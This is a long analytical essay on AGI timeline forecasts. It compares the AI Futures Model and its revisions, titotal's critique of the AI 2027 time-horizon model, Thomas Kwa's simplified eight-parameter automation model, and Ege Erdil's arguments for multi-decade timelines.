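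AI moves up the same scale as effective compute grows. At first it replaces only the weakest researchers, so the company's average taste rises slowly. The average rises faster once AI overtakes every researcher, and AI keeps improving after that. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would choose experiments worth about 50 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher's, before the model applies any upper limits. A survey with 12 responses roughly supports this curve within the human range, but nobody has data beyond that range.

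Takeoff could accelerate without any additional chips if taste improved faster than ideas got harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It didn't happen with Lifland's median parameters in December. Doubling the efficiency of software improved AI's taste by about 19%, but keeping up the pace took about 24% more research effort. In the project's formula, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With β at 0.315 and m at 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But the parameters vary between simulations, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of them.

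Lifland revised these numbers in August after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which was testing AI systems' research taste. He raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and of a top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's estimates were already 3 and about 4. These guesses differ fairly little, but if nothing else in the December calculation changes, Lifland's make each doubling about 7% longer than the last, so the feedback fades, while Kokotajlo's make each about 10% shorter, so it speeds up.

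*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, offers some direct evidence on this. It estimates that each 4.6-point rise in ECI improves AI's choice of experiments enough to match the benefit of doubling the compute for them. At 15 ECI points a year, that improvement would take less than four months. This figure leaves out some components of research taste and assumes that ECI will keep rising at the rate seen since a recent break in the trend. It also can't be used directly in the calculation above, because doubling the compute for experiments much less than doubles research speed in the AI Futures Model.

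Another change in August made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A company that discovers a better algorithm has to train a new AI before it benefits, and the change added this delay to the model.

In December, Lifland's median simulation took about five years to get from an AC to superintelligence. He and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff, with medians of about 2 years and 1.5 years respectively, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast companies should advance AI, cites 1.5 years as the group's estimate for the shorter step from an AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are rougher than the rest because the model simulates AI research and converts the result into general ability only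 very approximately.

### What the authors forecast

Each author starts from the model's output and then adjusts it. The table shows their adjusted medians for the AC, except in the last row, which is for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
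| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

Lifland made the largest adjustment in December, moving the model's late 2030 date to mid-2032. The group later gave his date as early 2032. He worried most about undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had added time to the *AI 2027* model's output for the same reason and was later glad he had. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow AI progress in ways the model misses. He gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after 2085. In August he again adjusted for both concerns.

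In December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he followed the model instead and widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that AI progress would become extreme by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He thought AI's two most serious limitations might be that it can't keep learning on the job and that it needs far more data than people do. He wasn't sure AI had to overcome either one before it could automate most AI research.

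He also had private information that he expected would shorten his timelines within a few months. He weighed this against a general wish to err on the side of caution and left his median unchanged. That's odd, because a forecaster who expects to shorten his timelines already has reason to shorten them.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates more than a year earlier. After METR published a revised set of tasks and tested several new models, both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo was so impressed by one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the horizon he thought an AC needs from three years to one. With a doubling time of 4 months, that cut alone would bring the AC about six months closer. Another reason for the earlier dates was the revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which was earning more than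 $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

In August, Kokotajlo moved the model's AC date only one month earlier, because progress so far, compared with the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested mid-2027. Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his concerns was that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back coding.

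Halstead also changed the model's takeoff times. He gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for AI that improves chip production. He gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for slow steps the model might leave out. Nobody has measured either limit, but readers can see exactly what he changed.

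In August Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR sooner than the other authors did, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. In November all the authors moved to much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. A SAR is by definition also an AC, so this forecast implies an AC by then too.

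A METR investigation at Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters estimated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. They published quickly, and warned that their modelling might contain errors but probably none large enough to change the main conclusion.

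The new forecast relies heavily on one investigation of one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might hold research back, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

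METR's range is also wide, and at its low end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which is within what Greenblatt had already expected for 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the authors have moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

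## Outside checks on that model, and a simpler one

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier model that the group released with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Outside readers soon found serious mistakes in the earlier model. The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. Titotal examined the code as well as the write-up, and ran that model backwards to compare its results with the past.

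The April model used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time horizons at 80% success until they reached the length a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for each further skill a superhuman coder would need. With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 and the RE-Bench method gave December 2028. Most of the argument since has been about the time-horizon method, because it is simpler and its results depend heavily on one assumption.

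### How the horizon becomes infinite

The authors gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Let T be the length of the first doubling and g the fraction by which each later one is shorter. The first n doublings then take

T + T(1 − g) + T(1 − g)² + … + T(1 − g)^(n−1) = T × [1 − (1 − g)^n] ÷ g

As n increases, (1 − g)^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T ÷ g. With the authors' values of T = 4.5 months and g = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in about January 2029.

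T ÷ g doesn't include the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. titotal pointed out that even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that horizon before the end of 2029. The table compares this curve with one on which every doubling takes 4.5 months. It uses the horizons that Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed, counts 2,000 working hours to a year, and ignores any speed-up from AI doing research.

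| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait if each is 10% shorter | Wait if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 45 months | 234 months |

Lifland's requirement was 80 times Jurkovic's, but the difference adds only about eight months on the curve where each doubling takes less time than the last. A Reddit user ran the group's code with the nanosecond start. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations with doublings of equal length took much longer.

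The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) has a good answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and applying the 10% rule backwards over those doublings gives a first doubling of about 16 years. The wait for an infinite horizon would then be about 160 years.

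This answer doesn't address the more practical part of the complaint. The date depends on T, which came from a few noisy measurements, and g, which was a guess. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20% it would take under 23. The April model used exactly 10% in every simulation that followed this curve, so its range of dates left out the uncertainty in g, one of the largest in the model. Lifland added a range for g in an update soon afterwards.

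Past data can't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data about equally well. One predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicts a horizon of a few months. Other curves that arguably fit the data reach Lifland's ten-year requirement anywhere from mid-2026 to never. METR's long-run trend, which assumes a constant doubling time, reaches it in 2035.

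### Why doublings might get shorter

Kokotajlo expects AI to reach an infinite time horizon eventually. The defenders' main argument is that it never would if every doubling took the same amount of time. METR researchers made the same argument when they introduced the metric. An infinite horizon requires AI to do only the tasks that people can do, so AI could reach it even though other tasks might be too hard for any AI.

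Lifland, who wrote this part of the reply, tested the idea by imagining human coders who work 100 times as fast. If their performance varied, they would sometimes pick a bad approach and run out of time, even on a task that a normal coder had finished. But if they could make 100 separate attempts and recognise a success, their chance of finishing would be 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the chance that one attempt works. If p is 2%, their chance of finishing is 87%, which is above the 80% threshold however long the task is.

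This is a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, if AI ever becomes that good, but it is much less informative about the next few years. The authors concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think an earlier and more gradual change is more likely.

Their other argument does apply to the next few years. Short tasks mostly test specialised knowledge, which AI has to acquire one subject at a time. Long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills are similar across long tasks, so AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

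Lifland tried to estimate this without first checking how his estimates would affect the forecast. He compared the step from a one-hour task to a four-hour one with the step from one week to four weeks, and his answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. When he compared the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years, his answers implied about 30%. He concluded that the model's curve was probably too steep for short tasks and not steep enough for long ones. He found no better curve that was as simple, so the December model kept the same one, with a median of 8%.

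titotal has the opposite intuition about long tasks. An amateur can often do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job takes someone with years of experience. Current AI learns from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side offers a measurement of how much harder long tasks are, so a forecaster has little basis for choosing between 0% and 10%. The authors agree that METR's data is weak evidence either way, but in December they said that 45% had been too little weight for shortening doublings.

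### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project rejects most of the critique but accepts several points, and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The most important was a mistake in how the code estimated AI's effect on the speed of research. Lifland thought AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. To estimate the speedup halfway between those points, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1, much as the newer uplift calculation does. Those parts are 0.1 and 7.5, and their geometric mean is 0.87, so adding back the 1 gives 1.87.

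The mistake became obvious when titotal ran the model backwards and got a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Correcting it moved the median later by nine months. Another reader, Peter Johnson, also earned $500. Together, the corrections, including a few the authors found themselves, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

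The authors also conceded that a graph they had published on the *AI 2027* website and on social media was wrong. It showed the time horizons of past AI models and a curve rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. titotal also established that the curve hadn't come from the model. Lifland had drawn it as a rough illustration and ran out of time to replace it.

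Well after the critique appeared, the authors discovered that a coding error had made the graph wrong. They had meant to make each doubling of the horizon 15% easier than the last, but the code applied this to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 100 seconds becomes 10,000 seconds, not 200. The published curve climbed much faster during 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but reached a similar level by the start of 2027.

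The error mattered because Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had used the graph to argue that new AI models were keeping up with the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure. The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug but argues that the wrong graph understated its case. The model's actual path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have been further ahead of it. That is a fair point about the speed of progress, but Kokotajlo had cited the results as consistent with each doubling taking less time than the last, and the project concedes that they provide little evidence about whether that is happening.

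The problem with the RE-Bench method was that its write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulations used dates each forecaster had chosen by judgement. The authors say the curve informed those dates and that people should be free to adjust a trend they think is misleading. They agreed they hadn't made this clear, and they dropped RE-Bench from the next model. The critique contained an error here too, since titotal accused the authors of leaving the chosen dates out of the write-up, then found them there.

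Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025), called the critique valuable but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. His objection doesn't affect the conceded errors, because in those cases the code or the graph didn't do what the forecasters themselves intended.

### Whether to use a model like this at all

The authors and their critic also disagree about how useful a flawed model is. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a good record of matching data. Instead of offering a rival forecast, titotal recommends plans that would work across a wide range of futures.

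Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school must commit a lot now for benefits spread over a whole career, and AGI might arrive before most of those benefits do. Someone who ignores AGI is assuming that it is far away, and someone who refuses all large commitments is assuming that it may be close. He would rather write down a probability and argue about it. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, adds that most people are doing nothing about AI, so a critic worried about extreme uncertainty should be at least as worried about them as about the few who took *AI 2027* too seriously.

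Lifland is right that the choice is between better and worse guesses. But the law student needs only a rough probability. The April model gave exact months and came with a 300-line program, which made it look more precise than a rough guess. The group later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

### The December revision and the stated uncertainty

The December model's delay of three to five years also came mostly from changes in modelling, and the authors' own forecasts moved later too. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median forecasts for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and explains most of the changes.

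| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reason for Lifland's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The two April methods gave early dates |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the April model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |

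Several newspapers, including the Guardian, made the revision look larger than it was by treating 2027 as the group's old prediction and comparing it with the new model's median. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were already later. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median.

The new dates were still within the old range, since even before the corrections the time-horizon method gave a 45% chance that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. The drop in the chance of one by then, from 55% to 30%, is more informative because it came almost entirely from fixing mistakes. The original 55% reflected uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the rest of the model was right, but not the possibility of a bug, a missing step or a badly chosen curve.

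Lifland did allow for those things when he added time to the model's output. In April 2025, his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, a year or more later than either method's result. The corrections moved the time-horizon method's result most of the way to his date. His adjustment was a guess, but readers who used the model's output without a similar allowance were overconfident. An allowance of several years seems reasonable for models this new. There is no strong reason to expect the next mistake to have made the dates too early as well.

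The group's November 2026 forecast is close to the date that the uncorrected April model gave. This doesn't show that the model was sound, because the new date rests mainly on new evidence and the old one depended partly on a bug.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, approached these problems differently, by simplifying the model as much as he could. His version, which he published in February 2026 after about 15 hours of work, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and it doesn't treat coding separately.

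The simpler model consists mainly of two equations. As in the larger model, S is software efficiency, C is compute, and effective compute E is C × S. Here L is the human research workforce and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

growth rate of S = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

f = 1 ÷ [1 + (H ÷ E)^v]

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the same workforce concentrates on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation is an S-shaped automation curve, where H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.

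The steepness v is easier to understand as 1/v. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), so a larger 1/v means slower automation. METR describes the values below as educated guesses, which Kwa took from other models and from asking around.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of AI research that AI could do, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
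| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human workforce, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly, falling to 1.25x a year by 2058 |

Kwa made three assumptions that he expected to push the date later:

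- Time horizons get no accelerating trend of their own. Software efficiency starts at its current growth rate and speeds up only if research does.
- AI never automates all of AI research. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, unlike the one in the AI Futures Model.
- Progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. However fast AI does its share, total labour rises by at most 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 100 times at 99% automation.

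Kwa's first equation also makes the date earlier, because it allows a company with a fixed workforce and unlimited compute to make unlimited progress, which the AI Futures Model rules out. Kwa argues that this hardly matters, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he simulates.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 (Kwa's note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). In most simulations, by 2035 AI companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as they do now, and software is at least a thousand times as efficient.

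The date is easy to reproduce roughly by hand. Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in January 2026, 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, and effective compute keeps growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. The automation curve turns the two percentages into a required increase in effective compute:

ln(99 ÷ 1) − ln(40 ÷ 60) = 4.60 + 0.41 = 5.0

5.0 × 2.85 = 14.3, and e^14.3 is about 1.5 million

years = 14.3 ÷ ln 13 = 14.3 ÷ 2.56 = 5.6

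That puts 99% automation in mid-2031. The full model includes the speedup from AI's own work, but its median is about a year later because it also includes ideas getting harder to find and compute growing more slowly after 2029.

The acceleration from automation is surprisingly weak. Going from 40% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 60 times as much human labour. With labour's share and the combined returns at the middle of their ranges, α is about 0.21, so the extra labour speeds up research by a factor of only 60^0.21, or about 2.4. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute. Because Kwa leaves out research taste, he uses his model to forecast when AI will automate AI research, not how fast takeoff would be afterwards.

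### Which inputs move the date

In Kwa's tests, slower automation and a higher β delayed the date most. In the hand calculation, raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 lengthens the same path from 2.9 years to 8.2 and moves its end from late 2028 to early 2034. Labour's share of the returns makes little difference, since labour and compute are both growing quickly.

Kwa found that either setting alone has to be extreme to make the predicted date much later. A β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before it reaches 2036. At that value, AI would need 37 times as much effective compute to get from 50% to 73% automation. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. By a stall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design, and companies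 run out of useful new ways to spend resources on improving AI.

The AI Futures Model is far more sensitive to a single input. Kwa reports that changing the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year difference is larger than most disagreements between the model's users. titotal criticized the same factor in the April model, where it was the g in T ÷ g. Kokotajlo's switch to equal doublings had moved his date by only five years, so Kwa presumably tried a wider range of values or started from different settings.

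Kwa proposed dropping time horizons and relying on more direct measures such as uplift, which he thought would narrow the range considerably. One reader of METR's note doubted that uplift would narrow it much, and thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues later switched to uplift, which made their forecast less dependent on g, but estimates of current uplift vary so widely that a large uncertainty remains.

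### How much the agreement proves

The December version of the AI Futures Model put the Automated Coder in about 2030, and Kwa's much simpler model put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The events differ because Kwa's covers research as well as coding but leaves the last 1% to people. Still, the dates are close, and METR takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification.

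Kwa removed the shortening doublings and most of the parameters, made several assumptions that should delay the result, and still got a date in the early 2030s. This answers one of titotal's objections, which could reasonably lead a reader to suspect that early dates come from shortening doublings or from the freedom that dozens of parameters give a modeller. A forecaster can therefore reject the most disputed part of the AI Futures Model and still expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a decade.

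But Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and kept its S-shaped automation curve and its rule for how ideas get harder to find. He also based his projection of compute after 2030 on the larger model's. If effective compute stops translating into automated work at the expected rate, both models will be wrong. Kwa would have liked to check his model against earlier years, but thinks that is probably impossible because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

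Kwa's dates also fall close together partly because of the ranges he chose for his inputs and because he sampled each input independently. Few simulations therefore combine slow automation with a high β, the combination that produces dates after 2036. If both depend on something the model leaves out, such as how much AI research involves judgement that is hard to test, they could occur together more often. Late dates would then be more common than the simulations suggest.

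A reader of the AI Futures Project's reply, who works on AI safety, wrote that there is a better than even chance that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough, because current AI has become extremely knowledgeable but its basic weakness at managing long projects has hardly changed. Neither model includes this possibility, and nobody knows how to put a date on a breakthrough. Adding one to either model would make the range of dates much wider and very early arrival much less likely, even if compute and software grew exactly as the models predict.

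## The case for decades rather than years

Ege Erdil thinks all these models may lack something important. At Epoch AI he worked on models of the same kind as Davidson's, but he only partly trusted them. Between the 2023 debate and April 2025, his median forecast for AI that can do all remote work dropped from 40 years away to 20. That is still much later than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's dates, even allowing for the wider range of work his forecast covers.

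### How the same data gave 4, 13 and 40 years

In 2023, companies could still multiply training compute just by spending more on chips. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would slow because it would depend on new data centres and chip factories. She gave about a 25% chance that AI able to do 99% of remote jobs would arrive before this slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. If such AI doesn't arrive by then, the expected wait is much longer, so a moderate difference in probability can move a median forecast by many years. Oliver Habryka, who hosted the debate, thought that this and their other disagreements explained some of the gap between their medians of 4 and 13 years, but not most of it.

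They also disagreed about how much extra time to allow for things going wrong. Kokotajlo would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend in chip performance to allow for such delays. Erdil preferred to multiply the whole wait, unless he had a specific reason to add a fixed number of years.

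Erdil's median was 40 years mostly because he gave compute models a 50% chance of being wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a model gives a 65% chance of this AI within 20 years and 80% within 40, and that the chances are only 10% and 20% if the model is wrong. With equal weight on each possibility, the combined chance reaches 50% at 40 years. With 70% weight on the model, it is already 48.5% at 20 years. A fairly small gain in confidence in the model can therefore nearly halve the median. Erdil's range was also extremely wide, with a one in three chance of waiting more than 75 years and a one in five chance of waiting more than 175.

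Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ended in superintelligence in late 2026. At each stage, the three forecasters estimated the chance of AGI by 2027, assuming everything up to that point had happened.

| Stage of the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
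| Late 2024: a popular assistant works on tasks in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a still larger model plays some video games decently on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

(Kokotajlo later explained that this was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median.)

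Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% is misleading because he had read the last stage as AI running the whole company. He said that if AI automated only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. Cotra and Kokotajlo expected the first AI able to automate research to be worse than people at learning unfamiliar things, but good at research because companies had trained it for that. They thought it would still speed up everything else. Erdil thought AI with such gaps might remain useful but specialized for a long time.

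Erdil and Cotra agreed on evidence that would bring their dates forward. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. The same result would move Cotra towards Kokotajlo's view.

### Skills that people find easy

Erdil bases much of his case on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers mastered arithmetic and chess long before they could do things that almost anyone can do, such as tidying a room. In the March 2025 podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil discusses what this implies for office work with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch. Barnett expected fast economic growth from AI two to three times sooner than Erdil did.

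Erdil's example is chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective compute to play like a world champion as to play like an average club player. Two people can differ by that much at chess although their brains are about the same size and use about the same energy. Traits that evolution has heavily optimised don't vary so widely. The best and worst human bodies, for instance, don't differ 100,000-fold in how much food they need. Erdil infers that evolution hardly optimised people for chess, which made human play easy for machines to match. Evolution has probably optimised people far more for skills that nearly everyone has, so those should be harder for AI to match. He includes among them common sense and the ability to carry out plans and adapt them when circumstances change.

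The argument gives some reason to expect these skills to come late, but it doesn't say how late. It is also unclear that planning belongs in the group. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, pointed out that long-term planning is one of the main things separating people from other animals. If it evolved recently, the paradox suggests that AI should master it quickly. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from. (Besiroglu is Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, in which Patel has invested.)

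At the time, Erdil could point to some strange failures. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in an old Pokémon game, but it got stuck there for two days when it played. In another test, models had to find a password in one of a series of numbered files and paid a dollar for each file they opened. The instructions said that if a file was empty, all lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In a variant with ten files and no such clue, the password was worth $3 and cost about $5 on average to find, so the sensible choice was not to play. The models usually played and lost money.

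Besiroglu, whose dates were about five years or 20% earlier than Erdil's, put rough numbers on the idea of missing skills. Over the previous decade, he said, training compute had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. AI had gained perhaps three major abilities in that time (complex games, language and abstract reasoning), or about one for every three factors of ten. He thought only three or four more factors were possible before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. (In *Epoch After Hours*, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla gave a similar figure, a 10,000-fold increase by 2030.) At the old rate, AI would gain only one more major ability from that growth. Besiroglu thought it might still need at least three: coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound.

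This calculation depends on how one counts abilities. Barnett suggested that only two or three might remain to be solved, and that solving one could create a lot of value by itself. Patel objected that reasoning had taken only a small amount of extra compute once good language models existed, so acting independently might also take little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. In 2015, he said, it would have required huge amounts of data, tens of thousands of chips and several inventions not yet made. He expected that independent action would take years of work to solve and would then look easy too.

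### Why better software may not be enough

Kokotajlo's forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development once it can do AI research. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) doubts that this could happen through software alone. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He told Patel that METR's research tasks come with clear instructions and a score, whereas real researchers work in large codebases and often have vague goals.

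Even AI that could do all the work of AI researchers would need chips for experiments and data from the real world. According to Erdil, many of the most important advances in software only work at large scale, so researchers with too few chips couldn't have discovered them. If that is right, continued gains in software efficiency depend on growth in compute. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful experiments.

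Erdil says these arguments are not very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. If his arguments failed, he would put that chance at about 50%. The AI Futures Model also limits how much extra labour can achieve without more chips, but its range for that limit goes up to about 200 times. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how high the limit is.

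Besiroglu made a similar point about the economy when he said that calling AI's likely effects an intelligence explosion is like calling the industrial revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil likewise argued to Barnett that automating mathematics wouldn't suddenly produce many new technologies, because mathematics is only one of many things a new technology needs.

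### How Erdil gets to 20 years

In his essay, Erdil estimates the date in two ways. The first uses the revenue of NVIDIA, which sells most AI chips. Jobs that Americans can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year, and he puts the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He thought there was about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

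He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. His preferred curve has the growth rate fall by about 30% with each doubling. The conclusion that full automation is decades away depends on the exact figure, though he says it doesn't. If revenue has to double seven times and the next doubling takes a year, all seven take 7 years with no slowdown, about 10 years if the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, about 15 at 20%, and about 26 at 30%. A forecaster could expect a noticeable slowdown and still put full automation in the 2030s.

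Erdil's other estimate compares computers with brains. He assumes that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 8 billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10²¹, the same as 4 million brains. He calculates that in 20 years, if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

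The world's AI compute has grown much faster than that since. Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that it is tripling every year. At that rate it would match all human brains by about the end of 2031. But if chips get about 30% cheaper each year, as they did over the past decade, spending would have to roughly double every year to sustain that growth. It would rise from Wiblin's figure of about $600 billion in 2026 to roughly $25 trillion in 2031, about a quarter of today's world economy. Erdil is probably right that growth will slow before then, unless AI has already made the economy much larger.

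The comparison with brains is less relevant to the Automated Coder, which only has to replace one company's engineers. The chips of 2024 already matched 4 million brains, so if AI gained the necessary skills, a shortage of computing power to run it wouldn't delay this milestone for decades. Erdil's case for a long delay here depends on the missing skills and the compute that experiments need.

### What an economic model adds

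Erdil expects economic growth to speed up eventually. He thinks AI could make the economy grow explosively once it has automated work in many industries, because companies could then reinvest the gains in more chips, factories and research. *GATE* (2025), his paper with Epoch colleagues, models this process in three connected parts.

One part of the model calculates AI's abilities from compute and algorithms. Another converts those abilities into the share of work that AI can automate. A third calculates how automation and new ideas raise economic output, some of which then pays for more compute and research. As in the AI Futures Model, new ideas get harder to find.

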